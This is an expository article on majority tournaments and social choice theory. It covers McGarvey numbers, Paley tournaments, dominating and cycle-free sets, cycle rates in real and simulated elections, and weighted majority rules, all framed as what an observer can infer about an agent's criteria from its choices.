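Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan conjecture that five criteria can't produce any Paley tournament with 23 or more options. This is true of all sufficiently large ones, because the share of arcs matched by the best ranking falls towards one half as the number of options grows. In any tournament that five criteria produce, that share is at least 3/5.

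### Limits for seven or more criteria

Nobody has found a specific tournament of manageable size that seven criteria can't produce. Counting shows that such tournaments exist. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan improved the earlier counts by considering only tournaments in which every option has the same number of wins, or as close to the same number as possible.

The improvement works because we can leave out one ranking. Suppose we know four of the five rankings and how many wins each option should have. The fifth ranking matters only for pairs that the other four split two to two. The lowest option in the fifth ranking loses all of its tied pairs, so the other four rankings must already give it all its wins. We can find an option that already has all its wins, count its ties as losses, remove it and repeat. This determines the whole tournament, so the number of suitable tournaments can't exceed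 the number of ways to choose four rankings.

The table combines the best limits. The second column starts from the result for 12 options and applies Fiol's method, which adds two options for every two extra criteria.

| Criteria | Can produce every tournament up to at least | Some tournament is out of reach at | Pairs at that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 options | 8 options | 28 |
| 5 | 12 | 22 | 231 |
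| 7 | 14 | 63 | 1,953 |
| 9 | 16 | 90 | 4,005 |
| 11 | 18 | 118 | 6,903 |
| 13 | 20 | 148 | 10,878 |
| 15 | 22 | 179 | 15,931 |
| 17 | 24 | 211 | 22,155 |
| 19 | 26 | 244 | 29,646 |
| 21 | 28 | 277 | 38,226 |

For example, an observer needs at least 15 options to prove that an agent has more than seven criteria, and may need as many as 63. The increase from 22 options for five criteria to 63 for seven is probably due more to the methods than to the tournaments, since the kind of count that gives 63 for seven criteria gives 38 for five.

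### One wrong choice can remove the proof

Reversing any single arc of the 23-option Paley tournament gives a tournament that five criteria can produce. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan had to find five suitable rankings for only one reversal, because the tournament's symmetry makes all 253 reversals equivalent.

This is a serious problem for experiments. Suppose that an agent's choices form this tournament, but each recorded choice has a 1% chance of being wrong. The observer would get a perfect record only about 8% of the time. A record with exactly one mistake would be consistent with five criteria, so the evidence for a sixth would disappear. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, about 22% of records would contain a mistake. As with the eight-option obstacle, a single mistake can also make an agent with five criteria seem to need more.

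Some of the 22-option tournaments still can't be produced by five criteria after certain arcs are reversed. In the example with x and y options, reversing any one arc from a y option to an x option gives another tournament that five criteria can't produce, unless the two options have the same number. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found their ninth example this way.

### Nineteen options force a four-to-one vote

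Five criteria can produce the 19-option Paley tournament, but only if at least one pair is decided by more than a three-to-two vote. This is another of Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's machine-checked results.

The larger majority can't be unanimous. Every arc of this tournament belongs to a three-option cycle, and five rankings can give the three arcs of such a cycle at most ten votes between them. If one arc had all five votes, the other two would share at most five, but they need three each. So at least one arc must have a majority of exactly four to one. At most 22 arcs can have one, because the five rankings have only 22 agreements beyond the three that each arc needs.

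An observer who knew that an agent had five equal criteria could therefore infer from its choices that some had wider support than others, but not which ones. Symmetry can move a four-to-one vote from any arc to any other, so every arc has the larger majority in some solutions and the smaller one in others.

The conclusion depends on knowing the number of criteria, as it does for the nine-option tournaments that force three criteria to agree. Seven criteria can produce the same 19-option tournament with a four-to-three vote on every pair. The conclusion also fails if any one arc is reversed, because five criteria can then produce the resulting tournament with a three-to-two vote on every pair.

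### Small dominating sets

A *dominating set* is a set of options such that every option outside it loses to at least one member. In the seven-option Paley tournament, options 0, 1 and 2 form a dominating set. No two options form one, because for any pair, some third option beats both.

If a few criteria can produce a tournament, it has a small dominating set, however many options there are. Alon and colleagues proved that three options are always enough for three criteria. An observer who finds a tournament with no dominating set of three or fewer options can therefore rule out three criteria.

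The proof starts at the top of criterion 3's ranking. If nothing beats its top option, that option is a dominating set by itself. Otherwise, let U be the longest list of options from the top of this ranking such that some option d outside U beats everything in U. Let c be the option just below U. Three facts then give a dominating set of four:

- Option d beats everything in U.
- Option c beats every other option that beats all of U. If one of those beat c, we could have added c to U.
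- Let u1 and u2 be the options in U that criteria 1 and 2 like best. Any remaining option must be below u1 in criterion 1 or below u2 in criterion 2, since otherwise it would beat all of U. Criterion 3 also ranks it below U, so u1 or u2 beats it.

We can then drop one option. Criterion 3 does not rank d above all of U, so criteria 1 and 2 both do. Since c beats d or is the same option, at least one of these two criteria ranks c no lower than d. Suppose that criterion 2 does. Then criterion 2 ranks c above u2, so criteria 2 and 3 both rank c above every remaining option for which we needed u2. Since c beats all of those options, the set c, d and u1 is enough.

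The exact limit for five criteria is unknown. Alon and colleagues constructed a tournament that needs at least four options in its dominating set. Fidler's *A Recurrence for Bounds on Dominating Sets in k-Majority Tournaments* (2011) proved that 12 options are always enough.

Alon and colleagues showed that, for k criteria, the limit grows no faster than k log k, but the worst examples they could construct grew only as k/log k. Ai and Yi closed this gap in July 2026 by constructing tournaments whose smallest dominating sets grow in proportion to k log k.

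### Why few criteria imply a small dominating set

Alon and colleagues' proof for larger numbers of criteria begins with a game. Alice and Bob each secretly pick an option, and the player whose option beats the other's wins. Alice also wins if they pick the same one. The game is at least fair to Alice, so some way of choosing at random gives her at least an even chance of winning, whatever Bob picks.

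With her probabilities, there is at least a 50% chance that her pick beats any given option or is that option. Each further pick made this way at least halves the chance of missing a given option, so about log₂ n picks are enough to dominate n options in any tournament. *Color Avoidance for Monotone Paths* (Mulrenin, Pohoata and Zakharov, 2024) notes that random tournaments need dominating sets of about this size, unlike tournaments that come from a fixed number of rankings.

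When there are few criteria, a fixed number of options can dominate all the others, however large n is. Suppose we pick 30 options. They divide each criterion's ranking into 31 gaps, and any other option's results against the 30 depend only on which gap it falls into in each ranking. With five criteria, there are at most 31⁵, or about 29 million, combinations of gaps, and so at most that many patterns of results. In an unrestricted tournament, there could be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The difference grows rapidly with the number of picks. A theorem from statistical learning theory uses this limit on patterns to prove that a dominating set of fixed size exists.

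### Why the dominating-set test is weak

To rule out five criteria with Fidler's result, an observer needs a tournament with no dominating set of 12 options. Paul Erdős showed that such a tournament must have at least 8,191 options, which make about 33.5 million pairs.

In a tournament with no dominating set of 12, some option loses to at most half of the others. If 11 of the options that beat it dominated the rest of that group, adding the original option would give a dominating set of 12 for the whole tournament. The group must therefore have no dominating set of 11. Because the tournament has at least twice as many options as the group, plus one, the lower bound on its size more than doubles each time the dominating set being ruled out grows by one member. The bound rises from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and eventually 8,191.

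Before the 43-option result, the only known way to give a specific example of a tournament that five criteria can't produce was to take a Paley tournament with about 600 million options. A theorem guarantees that no 12 options in a Paley tournament of that size dominate the rest.

The same problem appears with three criteria. A tournament with no dominating set of three needs at least 15 options, but the eight-option obstacle already rules out three criteria. A small dominating set also isn't evidence of few criteria. The 23-option Paley tournament has a dominating set of at most four options, because any tournament without one needs at least 31 options, yet five criteria can't produce the Paley tournament.

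### Large sets without cycles

Having few criteria also guarantees a large set of options among which the agent's choices contain no cycles. In an arbitrary tournament on n options, the largest cycle-free set may have only about 2 log₂ n members. Milans, Schreiber and West proved in *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments* (2011) that three criteria guarantee a cycle-free set of at least √n options.

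Their proof uses a theorem by Erdős and George Szekeres. Given any two rankings of n options, at least √n of the options appear in the same order in both, or at least √n appear in exactly opposite orders. If criteria 1 and 2 rank those options in the same order, the majority follows them. If they rank them in opposite orders, criterion 3 breaks every tie, so the majority follows it. Either way, the choices among those options form a ranking.

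For five criteria, Milans and colleagues prove that among n options there is always a cycle-free set of at least the fourth root of n. If criteria 1 and 2 rank some √n options in opposite orders, the other three criteria decide, and the first result applies to those options. If criteria 1 and 2 agree, then by a similar theorem there is a smaller set on which the other three either agree on every pair or are split on every pair. If they agree, the majority follows them. If they are split, at least one of them sides with criteria 1 and 2 on each pair, so the majority follows criteria 1 and 2.

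The guarantee for three criteria is close to the best possible. Ilic, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Acyclic Subgraphs in k-Majority Tournaments*, arranged n options in a triangular grid and found three rankings for which every cycle-free set has fewer than √(2n) + ½ members. With 5,050 options, their largest cycle-free set has at most 100 members, and Milans and colleagues' result guarantees at least 72.

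These guarantees are too weak to reveal much in an ordinary experiment. With 100 options, three criteria guarantee a cycle-free set of ten, but random choices could easily contain one that large too. Random choices would typically lack a cycle-free set of the guaranteed size only with at least about 290 options for three criteria, or about 3.4 million for five.

*On Ramsey Properties of k-Majority Tournaments* (Shapira and Yuster, 2026) greatly improved the guarantee for larger numbers of criteria. With 21 criteria and n options, Milans and colleagues had guaranteed a cycle-free set of size n to the power 1/59,049. Shapira and Yuster raised the exponent to roughly 1/20. For a million options, that still guarantees a set of only about two, so the improvement matters only for enormous tournaments.

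Their method also gives a more useful test. With three criteria, there are always two separate groups, each with about a sixth of the options, where every option in one group beats every option in the other.

To find them, divide the options into the top and bottom halves of criterion 1's ranking, and do the same for criterion 2. The options in both top halves beat those in both bottom halves. The remaining options form two equally large groups, one in criterion 1's top half and the other in criterion 2's. Now divide these remaining options into top and bottom halves by criterion 3's ranking. Those in the top half for both criteria 1 and 3 beat those in the bottom half for both, and the same is true for criteria 2 and 3. These three pairs of groups include every option, so each group in the largest pair contains at least about a sixth of the options.

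With 48 options, three criteria therefore guarantee two such groups of eight. An agent that tossed a coin for every pair would produce two such groups less than once in 600 tries. For five criteria, each group contains about a twentieth of the options, so 240 options guarantee two groups of 12, which coin tosses would produce less than once in 12,000 tries. This test needs hundreds of options instead of hundreds of millions, but the observer has to show that no suitable pair of groups exists anywhere in the record.

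## Election records in which thousands of voters look like five

The number of voters in an election is known, so an observer can compute the McGarvey number using only which option beats which and compare it with the true count.

Bachmeier and colleagues did this with PrefLib, an online library of real preference data covering political elections, opinions about films and sushi, and Formula 1 results. The data sets had between 4 and 44,000 voters. In 354 of them no pair of options tied, so the majority's choices formed a tournament.

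| Fewest rankings needed | Tournaments |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no cycles) | 294 |
| 3 | 58 |
| 5 | 1 |
| Unknown | 1 |

A single ranking explained 83% of the tournaments, and no solved case needed more than five. The tournament that needed five had 240 options. The undecided one had 242, and the SAT solver ran on it for a day without finding an answer.

One reason is that many of these elections had few options, and Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed that five criteria are always enough for up to 12 options. PrefLib later grew to 701 elections, but only 165 of them had at least ten options and not too many ties within the ballots (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*).

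The 240-option tournament, however, has 28,680 arcs. By the counting argument from the section on McGarvey's theorem, an agent that tossed a coin for each pair would almost certainly need at least 19 criteria. Five were enough here, so the voters' rankings must have had a lot of structure in common.

### Simulations with 51 voters

Bachmeier and colleagues also generated artificial elections with up to 21 options, 30 for each size and model. Four of their five models start from 51 voters:

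- **Uniform rankings:** each voter is equally likely to have any of the possible rankings.
- **Uniform counts:** every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely.
- **Common order:** the rankings scatter around one shared order, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses.
- **Plane:** voters and options are random points in a plane, and each voter prefers nearer options.

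The fifth model has no voters and tosses a coin for each pair. The table gives the average McGarvey number.

| Options | Coin tosses | Uniform rankings | Uniform counts | Common order | Plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 11 | 3.93 | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.87 | 2.33 |
| 21 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

With 21 options, the average McGarvey number for the models with voters ranges from 2.87 to 4.47, while the true number of voters is 51. Each McGarvey number is odd, so the average would be 4.47 if 22 of the 30 elections needed five rankings and the other eight needed three.

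With only 30 samples, differences of a few tenths between columns may be luck. For example, coin tosses on five options should give a tournament without cycles about 12% of the time, for an average of 2.77, but all 30 simulated tournaments had a cycle.

### Why the minimum falls so far short

A tournament on 21 options could not have shown that there were 51 voters, because 15 voters are enough to produce any tournament of that size. An observer would need at least 57 options to prove that there were 51 criteria, and counting the possible rankings guarantees that a suitable tournament exists only once there are about 800 options.

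The number of options doesn't explain the differences between the models, though. Those come from how the voters' rankings are related.

Even voters who rank options uniformly at random produce fewer cycles than coin tosses do, because each voter is consistent. A voter who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, so when majorities prefer A to B and B to C, a majority tends to prefer A to C. Three options form a cycle 25% of the time if a coin toss decides each pair, but only about 9% of the time if a large number of voters rank them at random.

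A common order has a stronger effect, even when each voter follows it only loosely. In these simulations, a ranking became 5% less likely with each additional pair it reversed from the common order. A voter agrees with the common order on two adjacent options only 51% of the time, and the majority among 51 voters agrees with it about 57% of the time. For the top and bottom options out of 21, the figures are 67% and more than 99%. The majority therefore departs from the common order mostly on options ranked close together in it.

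In the plane, voters may disagree much more. Two voters in opposite corners of a square can have nearly opposite rankings, yet the majority's choices still nearly form a ranking. The line halfway between two options separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Unless this line passes through the centre of the square, more than half of the square lies on the centre's side, so if the voters are spread evenly, the option nearer the centre wins. With enough voters, the majority therefore ranks the options by their distance from the centre. Cycles appear only because 51 random points are not perfectly even, and adding voters makes cycles rarer.

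The same argument works with more dimensions. *Map of Elections* (2024) examined 480 artificial elections and checked which had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option. Almost all of the elections that placed voters and options in a cube had one, even in 20 dimensions. Only one election with rankings drawn uniformly at random did.

If the majority mostly follows one order, a few rankings can imitate any number of voters. One criterion supplies the order. Two more can then reverse many arcs at once while cancelling on every other pair. Suppose there are 21 options, numbered in order, except that 3 beats 1, 6 beats 4, and so on up to 21 beating 19. These seven reversals create seven separate cycles, but three criteria are enough:

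- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, …, 19, 20, 21
- 3, 1, 2, 6, 4, 5, …, 21, 19, 20
- 20, 21, 19, …, 5, 6, 4, 2, 3, 1

The second and third criteria agree only on the seven reversed arcs, so the first determines the direction of every other arc. An electorate of 44,000 voters could produce the same record.

### How often real majorities cycle

The broadest evidence on national politics comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which uses surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. A cycle left no overall winner in only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

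Even when there is an overall winner, the parties or candidates below it can form a cycle, so Barbaro and Kurella also checked every set of three. Five of the 8,099 triples formed a cycle, or 0.06%, compared with about 9% for random rankings.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked at ranked ballots instead of surveys.

| Elections | Number | Average options | Average ballots | Share with an overall winner |
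| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian state and mayoral | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

(The averages for internet polls cover only those with an overall winner.)

Fewer than a quarter of the internet polls may have had cycles, because a tie can also prevent an overall winner. Ties are common in small groups. If 32 people choose at random between two options, they tie 14% of the time. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found an overall winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

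Both of the American exceptions were cycles. In a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council, with roughly 10,000 voters, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. All three beat Anderson and Gaskin, and Anderson beat Gaskin. Condorcet's three orders of Gordon, Worlobah and Arab, each followed by Anderson and then Gaskin, can reproduce all ten results. The other exception was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, where three candidates beat each other in a circle by 299, 557 and 46 votes.

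Barbaro and Kurella think cycles are rare because ideology shapes voters' preferences. If the parties lay along a line from left to right and every voter preferred nearer parties, there could be no majority cycle. Real voters don't fit this exactly, but it is enough that few of them put the middle party last.

The closest three-way contest in the study was the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, but a different sample of voters would be very unlikely to do this, even though the margins are tiny. The only strict ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which puts the centrist party last, and only about 5% of respondents held it.

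Theory alone would not have predicted that majorities would almost never form a cycle. When preferences depend on several dimensions, an overall winner is guaranteed only if the voters are arranged very symmetrically, and without that symmetry a cycle can run through all the options. Barbaro and Kurella found that voters in most countries judged the parties on more than one dimension. Three dimensions were enough to describe the ratings in 49% of the elections, and two in another 34%.

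### Correlated criteria inside one agent

Boehmer and Schaar collected 7,582 further "elections", some of which have measurements in place of voters and so are closer to an agent's criteria than any political election is. In one, the options are 216 cities and the 12 voters are indicators of quality of life. To compare data sets of different sizes, Boehmer and Schaar repeatedly drew 15 options and 30 votes from each, allowing the same vote to appear more than once.

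Most of the resulting elections had an overall winner, though some data sets differed from the rest. When there is no overall winner, either some option ties with at least one rival and loses to none, or every option loses to at least one other. In the second case there must be a cycle, because if we keep moving from an option to one that beats it, we eventually return to an option we have already visited.

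Boehmer and Schaar treat the city indicators as independent in principle, but an agent's criteria may well be correlated if one training process shaped them all, since the same rewards and examples would have influenced each one. An agent with many correlated criteria could choose without any cycles, so an absence of cycles does not show that it has only one criterion. All 294 cycle-free PrefLib tournaments fit a single ranking, though each came from at least four voters.

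An agent with no cycles among 21 options is still very unlikely to have several independent criteria with equal votes. If three such criteria rank the options at random, any three options have a one in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Among 21 options there are 1,330 triples, so we should expect about 74 cycles. With only five options, a lack of cycles is much weaker evidence. In the simulations with uniform rankings, 20 of the 30 five-option elections had no cycles, although all 51 voters had ranked the options independently.

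### What exact ties add

PrefLib also contained 185 majority patterns with at least one tie. The solver is slower when it has to reproduce ties, so Bachmeier and colleagues tried only patterns with at most 40 options and solved 85 of them. These needed up to eight rankings, more than any solved tournament needed, including the one with 240 options.

Ties raise the minimum number of criteria because they require an exact balance. With eight criteria, an option wins a pair if at least five support it, but a tie requires exactly four on each side. Changing one criterion's ranking often leaves a win intact, but if the change affects a tied pair, another criterion must switch the other way to restore the tie.

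Three options are enough to show the effect. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. One criterion can't produce a tie, and neither can three. Two criteria would both have to rank A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, so there would be no tie. The pattern therefore needs four criteria, such as these:

- A, B, C
- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A beats B by three to one, B beats C by three to one, and A and C tie two to two. This pattern has no cycle, yet it requires more criteria than any three-option tournament does. If A had beaten C instead of tying, one criterion would have been enough.

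Ties, unlike wins, can also be evidence against a large number of criteria. If each criterion is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, the chance of an exact tie is 27% with eight criteria, 11% with 50 and 2.5% with 1,000. An agent with many exact ties therefore probably has a fairly small, even number of criteria, unless its criteria come in opposed pairs that cancel out.

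These conclusions assume that no criterion rates two options as equal. A criterion with ties has the same effect as two strict rankings, each with half a vote, that break the ties in opposite ways. A pattern that needs eight strict rankings might therefore come from only four criteria with ties.

The observer must also know that each tie is exact. Election officials can count the ballots, but someone watching an agent may mistake a narrow majority for a tie. In the three-option example, that mistake would raise the apparent minimum number of criteria from one to four.

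## What the pattern says about weights

Most of the criteria so far have had one vote each, but an agent may weight its criteria unequally. Condorcet's three rankings produce the cycle A → B → C → A with weights of 34, 33 and 33 percent, and also with weights of 49, 49 and 2 percent, because any two criteria still outweigh the third. The criterion with 2 percent of the weight therefore affects these choices just as much as either criterion with 49 percent.

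### Every weight below one half gives the same cycle

We can draw the possible weights of three criteria as a triangle in which each corner gives all the weight to one criterion. Lines joining the midpoints of the sides divide it into four equal smaller triangles. In each corner triangle, one criterion has more than half the weight and determines every preference. In the middle triangle, every weight is below one half, and every point gives the same cycle. The cycle therefore rules out three-quarters of the possible weights, but any one criterion could still have any weight between zero and one half.

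The upper limit of one half on each criterion's weight holds for any number of criteria and a cycle of any length, because the other criteria must together outweigh that criterion on at least one arc.

No other pattern can lower this limit unless the observer knows something about the number of criteria. Take any list of criteria that produces the tournament and scale their weights down until they total 2%. Then add a ranking with 49% of the weight and its reverse with the other 49%. The two heavy criteria cancel on every pair, so the choices stay the same. So even with thousands of options, the tournament can't show that the heaviest criterion has less than 49% of the weight.

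If an agent's preferences form a three-option cycle, criteria with one of Condorcet's three rankings must together hold more than half of the weight, though the observer can't tell how they divide it. Each of these rankings agrees with two of the cycle's arcs, while the other possible rankings agree with only one. If criteria with Condorcet's rankings have a share W of the weight, the supports for the three arcs add up to 2W + (1 − W), or 1 + W. Each support is above one half, so the total is above 1.5 and W is above one half.

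### Vetoes and quotas

A criterion with exactly half of the weight can't make an option win a pair on its own, but no option can win without it, so it has a veto. Vetoes are more common when the agent requires more than a simple majority, for example 60% of the weight, before it chooses one option over another.

Under any such rule, a set of criteria is *winning* if it decides every pair of options on which its members agree. The rule's *Nakamura number* is the smallest number of winning sets with no criterion common to all of them. When any two of three criteria can decide a pair of options, the winning sets include {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Any two of these sets share a criterion, but no criterion is in all three, so the Nakamura number is 3.

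The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a rule can produce a cycle only if the number of options is at least the Nakamura number. In a cycle of r options, a winning set of criteria supports each of the r arcs. A criterion in all r sets would have to rank the options in a cycle, which is impossible. The r sets therefore have no common member, so r is at least the Nakamura number.

The reverse is also true. Suppose that r winning sets have no common member, and match each set to one arc of a cycle of r options. Each criterion is missing from at least one set. We choose one such set and start the criterion's ranking at the option where that set's arc ends, then continue around the cycle. The criterion then disagrees with that arc and agrees with all the others. Every criterion in a winning set therefore agrees with that set's arc, which produces the cycle.

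A criterion with a veto belongs to every winning set. All winning sets then have a member in common, so the rule can't produce a cycle of any length. A single cycle therefore proves that no criterion has a veto.

With k equal criteria and a quota q that is more than half of k but less than k, the Nakamura number is k/(k − q), rounded up. This is because a winning set can leave out at most k − q criteria, and winning sets have no common member only if each criterion is missing from at least one of them.

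For example, suppose that there are ten criteria and any seven can decide a pair. Each winning set leaves out at most three. Three sets leave out at most nine between them, so they always share a criterion, but four sets need not. The Nakamura number is 4, which matches 10/3 rounded up. These criteria produce a four-option cycle:

- three criteria: A, B, C, D
- three criteria: B, C, D, A
- two criteria: C, D, A, B
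- two criteria: D, A, B, C

A beats B by seven to three, B beats C by eight to two, C beats D by eight to two, and D beats A by seven to three. The other two pairs split five to five and six to four, so neither reaches the quota and both are undecided.

A quota also makes a cycle more informative about weights. If the agent needs 60% of the weight to prefer one option to another, any criterion with more than 40% has a veto. So if an agent with three criteria shows a cycle, each criterion must have between 20% and 40% of the weight. If the quota is two-thirds, the three weights must be exactly equal. But an observer can draw these conclusions only if they know the quota, which the choices don't reveal.

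### A few rules cover all possible weights

Under simple majority, two sets of weights are equivalent if the same side wins however the criteria divide. With three criteria, either one criterion decides everything or any two that agree decide.

*Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) lists the seven rules possible with up to five criteria. The last column of the table below gives the chance that three options form a cycle if each criterion ranks them at random.

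| Weights | What it takes to decide a pair | Chance of a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | the first criterion | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | any two of the first three | 5.6% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | the heaviest and one other, or the three others | 5.6% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | any three | 6.9% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | both heavy ones, or one heavy and two light | 7.1% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | the heaviest and one other, or the four others | 3.9% |
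| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | the heaviest and a middle one, the heaviest and both light ones, or both middle ones and a light one | 6.6% |

Mathematicians call these rules self-dual threshold functions. The OEIS entry *Number of NP-equivalence classes of self-dual threshold functions of exactly n variables* traces the list of them for up to five criteria to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory.

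The table omits weights that can tie, such as four equal ones. If such weights produce a tournament, more than half of the total weight still supports each arc, so a small enough change in the weights can make ties impossible without changing any choice. One of the seven rules then fits the tournament with the same rankings.

Two criteria can have very different weights and still play the same role. Berend and colleagues study groups of advisers who answer a yes-or-no question, each with some chance of being right. The best rule for such a group gives an adviser who is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). In one of their examples, the advisers are right 87%, 84%, 63%, 57% and 56% of the time. The formula gives them about 41%, 36%, 12%, 6% and 5% of the total weight, and these weights always produce the same decisions as the last rule in the table. The second adviser has three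 times the weight of the third, but swapping their weights would never change a decision.

The number of rules grows quickly with the number of criteria but remains finite. Isbell (1959), in *On the Enumeration of Majority Games*, counts 21 for up to six criteria and 135 for up to seven. By OEIS's figures, the total for up to eight is 2,470. These counts treat two rules as the same if they differ only in which criterion has which weight.

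An observer who knew the winner of every possible division could still not recover the weights, or even a unique simplest version of them. Isbell gives two sets of whole-number weights for twelve criteria:

- 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 12, 23, 28, 31, 31, 38
- 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 12, 23, 28, 31, 31, 37

Both sets give the same winner in every case, and neither can be made smaller without changing the rule.

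We also can't infer much about the weights from how often an agent's choices cycle. Kalai (2018) explains in *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* that the chance of a cycle depends on how well a rule withstands errors in counting votes. But in the table, the rules with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 1, 1 have exactly the same chance of a cycle, one in 18, and correlations between the criteria could easily hide the differences among the other rules.

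### More votes than criteria

The McGarvey number is a count of votes, and a criterion with a weight of 2 is equivalent to two votes. An agent with unequal weights may therefore have fewer criteria than its McGarvey number.

For example, the four unequal criteria that produced the eight-option obstacle earlier follow the weighting rule 2, 1, 1, 1, which takes five equal votes to reproduce.

Here the choices do reveal something about the weights if the observer knows that the agent decides by weighted majority among exactly four criteria. Only three rules are possible. One is equivalent to using a single criterion and another to using three equal ones, and neither can produce the obstacle. The agent must therefore be using the third rule, which can be written with weights 2, 1, 1, 1. Under this rule, one criterion has less than half of the total weight, but more than half when combined with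 any one of the others, so the four weights can't be equal.

These conditions still allow the heaviest criterion to have anything between 25% and 50% of the total weight. For example, weights of 28%, 24%, 24% and 24% satisfy them, and so do 49%, 47%, 2% and 2%.

The table of rules also gives the minimum number of different criteria for a given McGarvey number. The weights in each row add up to a number of equal votes that can reproduce that rule. This sum is at most 5 with four criteria and at most 9 with five. A McGarvey number of 5 therefore requires at least four different criteria, 7 or 9 requires at least five, and 11 requires at least six.

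This slightly strengthens the result about the 23-option Paley tournament. Because five equal criteria can't produce that tournament, no rule whose weights add up to five or less can either, which eliminates four of the seven rules. The remaining three have weights 2, 2, 1, 1, 1; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1; and 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. If any of them can produce the tournament, five unequally weighted criteria are enough.

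### Why unequal weights save so little on large tournaments

For large tournaments, unequal weights can't reduce the number of criteria by much in the worst case. The counting argument from the section on McGarvey's theorem shows this if we count the possible weighted rules as well as the possible rankings.

OEIS's *A002080* gives 81 rules for five labelled criteria, so choosing one takes 6.3 bits. Specifying five rankings of 42 options takes about 850 bits. Together, the rankings and the rule take about 856 bits, which is too few to specify every tournament on 42 options, since that requires 861. Some tournament on 42 options therefore needs more than five criteria, whatever their weights.

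The argument also works for larger numbers of criteria. *Cooperative Game Theory* (2025), a set of lecture slides from UPC in Barcelona, includes a theorem that any weighted rule for k criteria can be rewritten, without changing its results, using whole-number weights no larger than about 2^(k log k). Writing down all k weights takes roughly k² log k bits, or about n²/log n bits if k is about n/log n. A tournament on n options takes about n²/2 bits, so as n grows, the weights supply a shrinking share of the bits needed and the rankings must supply almost all of them.

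The number of criteria needed for the hardest tournaments therefore still grows at least in proportion to n/log n. It grows no faster, because Erdös and Moser's construction achieves that rate with equal weights, which are also allowed.

### What an observer could learn from known rankings

Suppose the observer knows how each criterion ranks the options, perhaps because someone designed the rankings, and wants only the weights. Each arc then gives a linear inequality on the weights, because the criteria that favor the preferred option must together outweigh those that favor the other.

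Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan use these three rankings of four options in a counterexample about Kemeny rankings:

- Criterion 1: B, C, D, A
- Criterion 2: A, C, D, B
- Criterion 3: D, A, B, C

Call the weights w1, w2 and w3. The agent's six choices give the following inequalities.

| Arcs | What they show |
| --- | --- |
| A → B, A → C, D → B | w2 + w3 > w1 |
| B → C, D → A | w1 + w3 > w2 |
| C → D | w1 + w2 > w3 |

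Six choices give only three different inequalities, which together mean that each weight is less than half of the total. The weights that satisfy them again form the middle piece of the triangle, which includes the ratios 1:1:1, 3:2:2 and 4:3:2.

The undetermined weights can matter a great deal when summarising the agent's values in one ranking. One such summary is the Kemeny ranking, with each disagreement now counted by the criterion's weight. With equal weights, the Kemeny ranking is D, A, B, C. With weights of 3:2:2, that ranking ties with B, C, D, A, and with weights of 4:3:2, B, C, D, A is the only best one. The two rankings disagree about four of the six pairs, although the agent's choices are the same under all three sets of weights. B, C, D, A even puts B above A, when the agent chooses A over B and that pair isn't part of any three-option cycle.

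More options can provide more inequalities, up to a point. Apart from unanimous votes, three criteria can divide in only three ways, four criteria in seven ways and five criteria in 15. Once the observer has seen each division, further pairs add nothing. With five criteria, 15 well-chosen pairs are enough to identify the rule, and no number of pairs can determine where in that rule's region the weights lie. (Repeated trials might narrow this down if the agent chooses less consistently when the margin is small, which comes up again with language models.)

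If we know the rankings, we can also test whether the agent decides by weighted majority. No weights fit if criteria 1 and 2 prevail over criterion 3 on one pair and lose to it on another. Sometimes no weights fit even though the agent treats every division of the criteria consistently. Isbell mentions 30 rules for up to six criteria that always pick a winner and under which extra support never hurts. Only 21 of them come from weights. For each of the other nine, the inequalities that the weights would have to satisfy contradict one another.

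### When no criterion has much power

Weight is a poor measure of influence, as the criterion with 2% of the weight shows. A common alternative is the Shapley–Shubik power index. If the criteria are added to a coalition one at a time in random order, one of them turns it from a losing set into a winning one. A criterion's power is its probability of being that one. With weights of 49, 49 and 2, each criterion has a power of 1/3. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the heaviest has a power of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6.

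Kalai's *Social Indeterminacy* uses this index to extend McGarvey's theorem beyond simple majority. A rule can produce every tournament on the given options if every criterion's power is small enough and the rule treats all options alike, always picks a winner, and never makes an option lose because it gained support. This covers weighted majorities as well as rules that no weights describe, such as a majority vote among many groups of three that each decide by majority.

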